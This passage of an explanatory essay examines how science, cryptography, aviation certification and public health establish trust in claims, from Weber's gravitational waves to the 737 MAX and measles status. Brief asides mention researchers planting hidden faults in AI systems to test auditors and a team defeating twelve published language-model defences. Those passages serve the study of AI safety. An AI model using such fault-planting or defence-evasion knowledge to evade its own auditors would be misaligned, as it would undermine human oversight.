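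Collins interviewed the physicists between 1972 and 1975. Some had judged the experiments by the reputation of the experimenter, the size of the laboratory or even nationality. He argued that negative results alone did not defeat Weber. A physicist he calls Q also campaigned for agreement on which experiments were competent, and a member of Q's group said that an ordinary paper would have "sunk without trace". By about 1975 almost nobody believed Weber, who never changed his mind.

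The philosopher Allan Franklin replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's claim. One was calibration, which tests whether an instrument responds to a known signal. Weber's critics sent pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them, but Weber's method of analysis missed such pulses. Weber argued that his method suited gravitational waves better, so the critics tried it on their own data and still found nothing. They also exchanged data and programs to check one another's work.

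Collins (1985), in *Changing Order*, had already argued that calibration did not have to end the dispute. An electrical pulse at one end of a bar may not affect it the way a gravitational wave passing through the whole bar would. Weber could have held out longer by rejecting the test. Franklin concedes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the case is unusual, because physicists seldom dispute whether a test signal is a fair substitute for the real one.

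Collins is right that calibration works only if both sides accept the substitute signal. But some of Franklin's other evidence does not depend on calibration. Weber admitted a programming error that created false matches between his detectors. He also reported matches between two detectors whose data turned out to be from times four hours apart. One gravitational wave could not have caused those matches, so physicists could see that his method was unreliable without first agreeing on whether the waves exist.

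### LIGO's false signal

The scientists who worked on LIGO, a pair of gravitational-wave detectors in the United States with arms 4 km long, tested their whole procedure on a fake discovery. They agreed that a few colleagues could secretly add signals to the data, or add none, and keep a record of what they had done in a sealed envelope. According to a set of slides (LIGO, 2017), this helped psychologically because scientists had to consider that a signal might be fake, even if they wanted a Nobel Prize, or real, even if they wanted to dismiss it and go to bed.

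On 16 September 2010, as part of an exercise, LIGO's detectors recorded a fake signal resembling two collapsed stars spiralling into each other. According to LIGO's account, hundreds of its scientists and colleagues from Virgo, a detector in Italy, spent the following months studying the signal without knowing it was fake. They calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence only about once in 7,000 years, and found no plausible fault that could explain it. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery, a separate committee checked the work, and the members voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to publish. They learned that the signal was fake on 14 March 2011, when they opened the envelope containing the answer in front of about 300 people.

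The analysts got two details wrong. They thought the signal came from two black holes, when their colleagues had meant to simulate a black hole and a neutron star, and they placed it in the wrong part of the sky. Both mistakes came from bugs in the software that created the fake signal. The analysts recovered the right values once they allowed for the bugs, so they had accurately measured what was in the data.

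The exercise showed that LIGO's scientists could recognise a signal of a kind they expected and agree on what it was. It was a weaker test of whether they would notice an unknown fault like OPERA's cable, because nobody can deliberately insert a fault that nobody has thought of. (AI researchers who plant hidden faults in AI systems, to see whether auditors find them, face the same limitation.)

LIGO detected a real signal on 14 September 2015. The team immediately checked whether anyone had inserted it artificially and found no trace of this. Collins, who was following the scientists' emails, was convinced within days. He writes that physicists can now judge a gravitational-wave detector by whether it finds the waves, which they could not do in Weber's time. The experimenter's regress is much less of a problem here because physicists now agree on what the right result is.

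### Fields where replication was rare

Psychologists seldom repeated one another's experiments before the 2010s, partly because journals preferred new findings. Their usual threshold for statistical significance was also lenient. A result met it if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time.

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers organised by the psychologist Brian Nosek, published replications of 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. The teams used the original materials where they could and consulted the original authors about their plans. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. The New York Times (2026) gives 39%, the share of replications that the teams judged to have matched the original result.

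The largest recent test is *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), which covers 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in fields from economics to sociology. The project was part of SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. The researchers had each replication plan reviewed in advance. A typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one originally reported. The replications gave a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original for 49.3% of the papers.

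The effects were also much smaller, with the median correlation falling from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in another, so that share fell from about 6% to 1%. Some shrinkage is normal if journals mostly publish significant results. If twenty teams study a weak effect with small samples, the few that reach significance will mostly be those in which chance exaggerated the effect, and readers will see only their papers. In a sample of 200 papers, the SCORE researchers estimated that about 90% of the reported results were significant.

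The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across the thirteen measures of success the researchers tried. Under the strictest, a replication succeeded only if the original effect fell within its margin of error. The most generous pooled the old and new data, which favours the original claim because the original evidence counts again. The 49.3% rate comes from only one measure, and some of the failures may be due to flaws in the replications, so it is misleading to say that half of social science is false.

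Replication raises a milder form of the regress. If a 2009 study of political behaviour showed Americans a picture of President Obama, it is unclear whether a replication should use Obama again or the current president. When the results differ, the original researchers can object that the new study tested something else. The SCORE teams had reviewers agree on the design before anyone knew the result, which makes that objection harder to use as an excuse.

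### LK-99

Replication can be very fast when it is cheap and many people care about the answer. In July 2023 a South Korean team posted two preprints about LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen. They claimed that it was a superconductor, with no electrical resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Every known superconductor needs extreme cold or very high pressure. The team reported that its samples' resistance dropped sharply near 104 °C, and released a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet.

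The preprints included a recipe that an ordinary laboratory could follow in a few days with common ingredients. Groups in several countries tried it, some posting their progress online, and most found no superconductivity. These results alone might not have settled the question, because the Korean team could have blamed the other groups' samples, as Weber blamed his critics' detectors.

By the middle of August, other researchers had explained what the Korean team saw. The recipe also produces copper sulphide, an impurity whose resistance falls sharply at about 104 °C because its structure changes. Ordinary magnetism could explain the partial floating. A group at a Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart then grew crystals without the impurity and found that pure LK-99 is an insulator. Most specialists dropped the claim within about a month, although members of the original team continued to defend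 it.

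## Surviving public attack

Laboratories could test LK-99 by trying to reproduce the reported result. Cryptographers, who design and break codes, have to judge whether anyone will ever find a quick way to read a message without its key. No experiment can show directly that nobody will, so they publish a design, invite one another to break it, and start to trust it if capable people try for years and fail.

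### What cryptographers can prove

One cipher does have a complete proof of security. If two people share a random key as long as their message and use it only once, an eavesdropper learns nothing from the coded message except its length. But keys that long are impractical for most purposes. Ordinary ciphers use a short key for any amount of data, so an attacker can in principle try every key. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values. A billion computers that each tested a billion keys a second would need about eleven trillion years to try them all.

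The designer of a cipher claims that no method of breaking it is much faster than trying every key. To prove this, she would have to rule out every possible algorithm, including those nobody has invented, and mathematicians don't know how to do that for any practical cipher. A proof that short-key ciphers can be secure in general would also show that P is not equal to NP. This would settle one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems, which asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.

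Cryptographers can often prove something weaker, called a security reduction, which shows that anyone who could break a scheme could use the same method to solve a well-studied mathematical problem. Many recent schemes, for example, rely on learning with errors (LWE). A computer can quickly solve ordinary linear equations such as 3x + 5y = 31, even with hundreds of unknowns, but in LWE each equation is slightly wrong, and these small errors make the unknowns very hard to find. Oded Regev proved that a fast method for LWE would also give a fast quantum method for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The security of a new scheme then depends on older problems that more people have studied, but nobody has proved that those problems are hard either.

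A security margin is the distance between the best known attack and the full scheme. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher of its kind, scrambles data in ten rounds with a 128-bit key. The best practical measure of its margin is how many rounds an attack can break while staying far faster than trying every key. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had sped up an attack on seven rounds by a factor of 200 to 800. According to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026), the attack still needs an impractical amount of data. A method published in 2011 covers all ten rounds but is only about four times faster than trying every key.

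### The AES competition

AES replaced the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government had adopted in 1977. IBM designed DES with secret advice from the National Security Agency, and outsiders suspected for years that the agency had planted a weakness. By 1998 a purpose-built machine could find a DES key in less than three days. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore searched for a successor in public.

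NIST called for cipher designs in 1997. It accepted 15 candidates in 1998 and asked researchers to help analyse them (NIST, 2001). The designers came from companies and universities in several countries, and each could improve their own chances by breaking a rival's cipher. Cryptographers found a weakness in Deutsche Telekom's candidate, Magenta, during the questions after its first presentation. In August 1999 NIST named five finalists: MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish. In October 2000, after another year of analysis, it chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen.

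Nobody had broken any of the five finalists, so NIST could not choose a winner from attacks alone. Rijndael won largely because it was fast and ran well on everything from smart cards to large computers. NIST also tried to compare the finalists' security margins, but it warned that such comparisons are biased against designs that attract more scrutiny. A simple cipher is easier to study, so researchers with only a year may find more partial attacks on it than on a complicated cipher that is weaker.

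### SIKE

A large quantum computer could quickly solve the mathematical problems behind long-standing methods for agreeing on secret keys over the internet. Nobody has built one, but an eavesdropper can record messages today and decrypt them later if someone does. In 2016 NIST called for replacements, known as post-quantum schemes, and received 82 submissions from 25 countries, according to Infobae's *Qué es la criptografía poscuántica* (2026).

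In July 2022 NIST selected four schemes and kept four more for further study, including SIKE, which was built on a method that David Jao and Luca De Feo had proposed in 2011. SIKE was the most compact scheme under consideration and used quite different mathematics from most of its rivals. On 30 July, news of an attack reached NIST's public forum. Castryck and Decru, in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, reported that their program had broken SIKE's lowest security level in about an hour on a single processor core.

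Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reported that the attack took about 2, 8 and 20 hours at the higher security levels. NIST intended the lowest level to be as hard to break as a cipher with a 128-bit key, and the highest as hard as one with a 256-bit key. Trying every key would take 2¹²⁸ times as long at the highest level as at the lowest, but this attack took only about twenty times as long, so larger keys could not make SIKE secure. The program also broke a smaller version of SIKE, for which Microsoft had offered a $50,000 prize, in less than five minutes.

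The attack relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, fourteen years before Jao and De Feo's proposal. Many capable cryptographers had studied the method, but few knew that part of geometry. Jao was surprised and disappointed, but told Quanta Magazine (*‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop*, 2022) that "at least it got broken now". Earlier that year, Ward Beullens had broken Rainbow, a finalist among the signature schemes, in about a weekend on a laptop.

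### The post-quantum standards and HAWK

NIST's web page *PQC Standardization Process* (2017, last updated June 2026) lists three finished standards and two more in preparation.

| Scheme | Purpose | Mathematical basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM | Agreeing on a secret key | Structured lattices | Standard since August 2024 |
| ML-DSA | Digital signatures | Structured lattices | Standard since August 2024 |
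| SLH-DSA | Digital signatures | Hash functions | Standard since August 2024 |
| FN-DSA | Digital signatures | Structured lattices | Selected in 2022, still in development in June 2026 |
| HQC | Agreeing on a secret key | Error-correcting codes | Selected in March 2025, final version planned for 2027 |

Organisations are already replacing the older public-key methods. Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms* reported in mid-2026 that most of the internet traffic the company handles used ML-KEM. NIST's standards will no longer allow the older methods after 2035, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*.

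Three of the five schemes depend on structured lattices, so NIST has been looking for signatures with other foundations. In May 2026 it advanced nine candidates to the third round of a separate contest. HAWK was the only one that used lattices. Experts had reviewed it for more than two years when Anthropic announced on 28 July that Mythos Preview had found an attack on it. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that the model took about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000, and worked under a researcher who did not specialise in lattices.

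The attack cut the estimated work of breaking HAWK-256, a small version meant as a target for researchers, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. One large server could now do it in under four hours. For HAWK-512, a version meant for real use, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ operations to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far too many for anyone to carry out. Even so, HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Larger keys would have restored the security margin but removed HAWK's advantage over its competitors. Qtonic Quantum points out that the designers had had longer than a day to decide, because Anthropic had shown them the attack in June.

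### Checking the attacks

Attacks also need checking, because a false one could make people abandon a sound scheme. On 10 April 2024, Chen (2024) announced a quantum algorithm that could solve some versions of LWE in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Regev's reduction extended the claim to the lattice problems. Aaronson (2024) wrote in *That IACR preprint* that the result would be "an extremely big deal" if correct, even though it did not quite break the main lattice schemes.

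The same day, D P (2024) asked in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, on NIST's public forum, whether the algorithm was valid and how much danger it posed. Others started comparing its requirements with the parameters of particular schemes, until Divesh Aggarwal told them that checking the proof mattered more. On 18 April Chen added a note that the ninth step contained a bug he could not fix. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had found the bug independently, according to Cryptography Engineering's *A quick post on Chen's algorithm*.

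Schneier (2024), in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, praised this as peer review working as it should, but also asked readers to imagine that nobody had found the mistake yet. The refutation mostly returned cryptographers to what they had known on 9 April, plus one more failed attempt, and did little to show that lattice problems are hard.

Something similar happened in August 2026, when Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services claimed in a draft paper to have a fast quantum algorithm for another problem connected to lattices by reductions. Within nine days, *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (fprox, 2026) reported critical errors in the draft and linked to a refutation in Lean. Simon posted a revised version in October, but his critics did not withdraw their objection, according to PostQuantum (2026).

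A third claim has held up better so far. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some structured-lattice problems, found by an unreleased Claude model, together with a Lean version of the main claims. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by 21 cryptographers, found that attacking ML-KEM and ML-DSA with the algorithm takes vastly more computation than previously known attacks, which were already infeasible. The algorithm has an advantage only if designers scale the schemes up in a particular way. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* explains that designers strengthen ML-KEM by adding more blocks of a fixed size, whereas the algorithm gains its advantage as the blocks get larger.

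The two standards therefore have as large a margin as before, but there is less reason to expect it to last. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum schemes while combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker has to break all of them. It also wants engineers to build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. This advice is sensible because it limits the damage if cryptographers have trusted the wrong scheme.

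### Defences for image classifiers

Machine-learning researchers have had much less success with a similar problem. In 2013 researchers showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier, an AI system that labels pictures, identify a school bus as an ostrich. Many papers then proposed defences, usually tested by their designers.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-tested nine such defences that a leading conference had accepted for that year. They defeated six completely and one partly before the conference took place. The referees had read the papers but had not tried to break the defences. The original tests had mostly used standard attacks, whereas a real adversary can study a defence and adapt to it.

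By 2020 most authors knew that they should try adaptive attacks on their own defences. Yet when Florian Tramèr and three colleagues re-tested thirteen newer defences for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), they got past every one. In 2025 a team that included Carlini did the same to twelve defences for language models, although the original papers had reported almost no successful attacks on most of them.

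Researchers have still made progress with image classifiers. One of the two defences that survived in 2018 was adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on altered images. On a standard set of small pictures, the early version labelled fewer than half of the altered images correctly, and by 2024 the best published result was about 74%. Other researchers have proved that certain classifiers keep the same label under any change below a stated size. These proofs rule out every attack below that size, which ordinary testing cannot do, but they cover only small changes.

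### When survival is good evidence

Attackers need to know a design to test it properly. Mobile phone companies kept a cipher called A5/2 secret for about a decade. Researchers reconstructed it in 1999, and in the same month others showed that it was extremely weak. The earlier lack of published attacks had shown only that outsiders did not know the design.

Attackers need a reason to try and a reason to publish. Anyone who breaks a candidate for a NIST standard can expect the paper to become well known, but a cipher that nobody cares about may survive because nobody has looked at it. An intelligence agency has an incentive to keep a successful attack secret. Britain read German messages enciphered with the Enigma machine during the Second World War, and the public learned of it only in the 1970s. Even a famous cipher with no published break may therefore have been broken in secret.

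It is harder to say how much time is enough. Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude estimate. After n years without a break, it puts the chance of one in the coming year at 1/(n + 2). That is 1 in 13, or about 8%, for SIKE after eleven years, and 1 in 30 for AES after 28. The rule ignores how close the attacks have come, so it is probably too pessimistic about AES, which still has a comfortable security margin. But it suggests that ten years without a break are weak evidence that a cipher can protect medical records for thirty years.

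Laplace's rule also assumes that next year's attackers will be no better than last year's. HAWK had survived attacks by human experts before an AI system broke its smallest version in days. Post-quantum schemes must also resist computers that do not exist. Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, said in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* that this makes findings about them hard to verify.

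More capable attackers can also strengthen the case for a scheme if they report their failures. Anthropic said that its model had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. CIRG counted the failure to find a better attack on unstructured lattices, along with new supporting theoretical results, as meaningful evidence that these lattices are secure.

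## Certification by an official body

Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that something meets a stated standard. An airline that has ordered a new aircraft needs a decision before it can carry passengers in it, and in most countries only a government authority can make that decision. Cryptographers, by contrast, can attack a cipher for decades without ever having to agree that it is secure.

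Certification differs from scientific acceptance in several ways. The standard has legal force, so an airline may not sell seats on an uncertified aircraft, even if every engineer trusts it. The applicant knows beforehand what kind of evidence to supply. An official signs the certificate and is accountable for it, and the authority can withdraw it later. By contrast, no official signed for the discovery of the Higgs boson, no office could revoke it, and physicists may still doubt it.

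A certificate shows only that the aircraft meets the standard. If the people who wrote the standard overlooked a danger, or the people who applied it relied on a false assumption, a certified aircraft can still be dangerous.

### One in a billion

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failures by how much harm they could do and sets a very low limit on the probability of the worst ones.

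| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

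The limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies separately to each way an aircraft's systems could cause a catastrophe. British regulators worked it out in the 1960s for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that 10% of these came from faults in aircraft system design. That gave a limit of one per 10 million hours for all such faults together. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each one per billion hours.

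The 10% was a rough estimate and the hundred was a convenient assumption. The FAA keeps the target because aircraft designed using it have proved acceptably safe in service. The target is also less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that if a single system just meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

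The FAA also has an older rule that no single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophe. Engineers must assume that any one part can break during a flight and show that the aircraft would survive. They cannot dismiss a failure because its calculated probability is low if experience shows that it can happen.

### Three billion hours

The obvious way to check the target would be to run a system and count its failures. Suppose that failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is

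P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

A regulator who wants 95% confidence needs a test so long that a system failing at exactly the maximum allowed rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through it without a failure. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives

T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

For a rate of one in a billion, T is about 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running continuously would take about 340 years. If one of them failed and engineers changed the design, they would have to restart the test, because the change might have introduced a new fault.

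The same reasoning applies to separate trials. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n for large n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

Modest reliability targets are practical to test. Littlewood and Strigini report that British guidelines for nuclear power stations never credited safety software with a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 each time it had to act. Engineers could support that figure by running about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure. The guidelines relied on separate safety equipment to make the whole plant safer than its software.

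In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered whether anyone could shorten the test for aircraft software. One proposal was to record how quickly a program improved as programmers removed its bugs, and extrapolate. They tried this on six experimental programs, with a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. Finding the last bug they had to remove to meet this target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program, because the large bugs show up early and the remaining ones appear very rarely.

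A long test without failures is also weak evidence that a program will run much longer without failing. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer with no other information who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000. To conclude that it will probably last a million hours, the observer must have had strong grounds for believing so before the test.

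### Redundancy, process and service history

Regulators therefore need other grounds, and the strongest is redundancy. Engineers can measure the failure rate of a part that fails once in 100,000 hours. If the aircraft carries two such parts and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion, which is well within the target. But a fire, a burst tyre or one mechanic's mistake can disable both at once, so the FAA asks manufacturers to look for such common causes.

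Software does not wear out, so a second copy of a program fails on the same input as the first. Engineers have tried giving the same specification to separate teams and taking a vote among their programs' outputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in the 1980s with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. Different versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Some inputs are harder than others, and separate programmers tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

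Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could show that versions fail independently enough. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, a system of three voting versions would fail about three times in 10 billion hours. If the versions shared a flaw that appeared once in 10 million hours, the system would fail hundreds of times more often, but a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal the flaw.

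Regulators also examine how the manufacturer developed the software, including how it wrote the requirements, reviewed the code and recorded changes. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that this evidence can support a claim of extremely high reliability. Even if a method has succeeded on all ten projects that used it, Laplace's rule gives it only an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding on the next. Industry guidelines for airliner software set no target for the probability of software errors because no method of estimating it was trustworthy enough. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability by statistical testing.

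Littlewood and Strigini called certification by good practice insufficient, and they were right that good practice does not prove software safe. Airlines have since used software certified in this way for more than thirty years, and investigators have traced few accidents to it. That record is reassuring, but it comes from passenger flights made after the software was certified. It also supports a new design only if that design is similar to earlier ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are.

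### The safety case

An authority can write detailed rules and check that a manufacturer followed them, or it can ask the manufacturer for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The method developed in Britain's nuclear industry after a reactor caught fire at Windscale in 1957. It spread to the North Sea after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended in 1990 that the operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case to the regulator, and Parliament's regulations required this from 1992.

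For an oil platform, the main claim might be that the crew can survive a gas fire until help arrives. The operator would support it with narrower claims, for example that sensors will detect a leak within seconds, that valves will cut off the gas, and that smoke will stay out of the crew's shelter for two hours. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as test records or calculations. A regulator who doubts the conclusion can then ask which valve test supports it. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) similarly calls for explicit claims from developers, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

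Safety cases suit new technology that has no detailed rules yet, which is why some AI developers have adopted them. But the company that writes a safety case usually wants to conclude that its technology is safe, and it can easily collect evidence for a conclusion it has already reached.

BAE Systems finished a safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, in 2005, and the Ministry of Defence accepted it. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had reached a very hot air duct. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the disaster, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". He thought the people involved had treated the work as paperwork because they assumed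 that an aircraft with thirty years of service was "safe anyway".

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them to be short, easy to understand, and written by people who knew the aircraft. He also suggested calling them "risk cases", so that their writers would look for dangers instead of trying to confirm that there were none.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 as a new version of an airliner that had been in service since the 1960s. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added a program called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down whenever a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air.

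US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on the agency's behalf, because the FAA has too few engineers to check everything. For the MAX, it delegated most of this work to Boeing, eventually including the safety assessment that covered MCAS. Boeing's engineers rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". They assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds.

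Because of that assumption, Boeing could let MCAS rely on one sensor, although the aircraft carried two. A single failure is allowed to cause a "major" condition. If the engineers had rated the condition "catastrophic", the FAA's rule against single failures would have prohibited the design.

In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, false readings from a single sensor made MCAS repeatedly push the nose down. The same readings also set off other warnings, which the pilots had to interpret while struggling to control the plane. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but the tests did not include those other warnings.

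Delegation made the mistake harder to catch, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA staff about MCAS. But more FAA involvement might not have been enough. The four-second assumption followed the agency's own guidance, so its engineers could have read the assessment and missed the same problem. Foreign authorities had largely relied on the FAA's certificate, so their approvals added little independent evidence.

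The FAA was slow to use its power to withdraw approval from the Boeing 737 MAX. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The agency told pilots how to respond to a malfunction and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash. The FAA followed two days later, after most other countries.

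The FAA kept the Boeing 737 MAX grounded for 20 months. MCAS, the plane's automatic flight-control software, now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the sensors detect a high nose, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls. Pilots must also train for its failure in a simulator. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that made manufacturers disclose more about such systems and gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf. In 2024 the FAA issued guidance, as the law instructed, asking manufacturers to document failures clearly, including how quickly pilots would respond to them.

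### Certifying that smallpox was gone

To certify the end of a disease, a health authority has to establish that it no longer occurs. The last person known to have caught smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977. The World Health Organization (WHO) did not declare the disease eradicated until May 1980.

Sampling villages alone could not show that a country was free of smallpox. If searchers visited 3,000 villages chosen at random and found no smallpox, then by the rule of three, up to 1 in 1,000 villages might still have it, or as many as 100 in a country with 100,000 villages. But smallpox survives only by infecting new people, and each case leads to the next within about two or three weeks. WHO required at least two years of active searching after a country's last case. To survive that long, the virus would have had to pass through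 at least 35 people in succession without anyone reporting a case.

Smallpox was unusually easy to look for. It had no animal host, nearly everyone who could spread it had a visible rash, and survivors often had scars. Searchers went from house to house with pictures of the disease, and WHO offered $1,000 for a report that led to a confirmed case. With these efforts in place, a lack of reported cases was evidence that the disease was gone, since people who saw a case had a good reason to report it.

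WHO ran the smallpox eradication programme, so it had an interest in announcing success. It therefore asked international commissions, made up largely of experts from outside the programme, to visit countries and inspect the evidence. The commissions could demand further searches before agreeing that a country was free of the disease. A global commission reviewed their findings and signed the certificate in December 1979. WHO's member states accepted it in May 1980, and nobody has found a natural case since.

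### Measles elimination status

Measles still circulates in much of the world, so a country can only eliminate it locally. Elimination usually means at least 12 months without endemic spread, or spread that continues within the area, according to CBS News' *Americas at risk of losing measles elimination status, U.N. agency warns*. Outbreaks started by travellers do not count against a country if they die out quickly, but the country loses its status if one chain of infection lasts 12 months.

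The United States eliminated measles in 2000, and in 2016 the Americas became the first WHO region to do so. The region lost its elimination status after measles became established again in Venezuela and Brazil, then regained it in 2024. In November 2025 the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's office for the Americas, again withdrew the whole region's status because the virus had circulated in one country, Canada, for at least 12 months (PAHO, 2025).

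On 17 November 2026, PAHO (2026) announced that the United States, Mexico and Bolivia had also lost their status. Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026) reports that a commission of experts had found the same genotype and lineage of the virus circulating without interruption for 12 months or more in each country. The commission recommended withdrawing their status, and PAHO's director accepted the recommendation. Genetic evidence helps distinguish one continuous outbreak from a series of short outbreaks brought in from abroad, since either could produce many cases.

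Much of the evidence came from the governments under review, as it had from Boeing. But *US loses measles-free status after continued spread of the disease, WSJ reports* (2026) cites a source familiar with the American government's confidential report, who said the government itself had found 12 months of continuous transmission. A criterion this specific makes it harder for an applicant to explain away a bad result.

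The United States and Mexico kept their measles-free status for about nine months after they stopped meeting its main condition. The Rio Times' *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status* (2026) reports that PAHO counted from 20 January 2025 in the United States and from 1 February in Mexico, so both had passed the twelve-month limit by early February 2026. PAHO said in its *Update on the review of measles elimination status* (2026), issued that March, that it would wait for the commission's regular meeting in November.

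A country that loses its measles elimination status faces no restriction comparable to the grounding of an aircraft. *Canada is poised to lose its measles elimination status* (CNN, 2025) quotes WHO as saying that there are "no formal consequences". The delay therefore mattered less than it did with the MAX. *US loses measles elimination status after nearly three decades* (CNA) reports that the United States must still submit a plan to correct the problem and then show that it has been free of the virus for 12 months. Canada declared its outbreak over on 19 October 2026, but it must meet the same condition, so it cannot regain its status before the second half of 2027.

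## Consensus and how it is measured

A consensus is agreement among nearly all relevant experts on a claim. Courts and governments usually ask whether the experts agree on questions such as whether smoking causes cancer or whether people are warming the climate. No authority can certify the answers to these questions in the way that an aviation authority can approve an aircraft to carry passengers. Researchers look for a consensus by surveying the experts, reading their papers, or analysing which papers they cite.

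### Surveys and literature reviews

Surveys seem the most direct way to measure consensus, but their results depend on who counts as an expert. In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published a survey asking Earth scientists whether human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Of the roughly 3,100 who replied, 82% said yes. Among climate scientists who published mostly on climate change, 75 of 77 (97%) said yes. These specialists know the evidence best, but people who doubt a field's assumptions may be less likely to make a career in it.

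Respondents may also understand the same question differently, and rewording it can change how many agree. In *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, the philosopher Boaz Miller reports Steve Fuller's objection that such agreement is accidental because each person may hold the belief for separate reasons.

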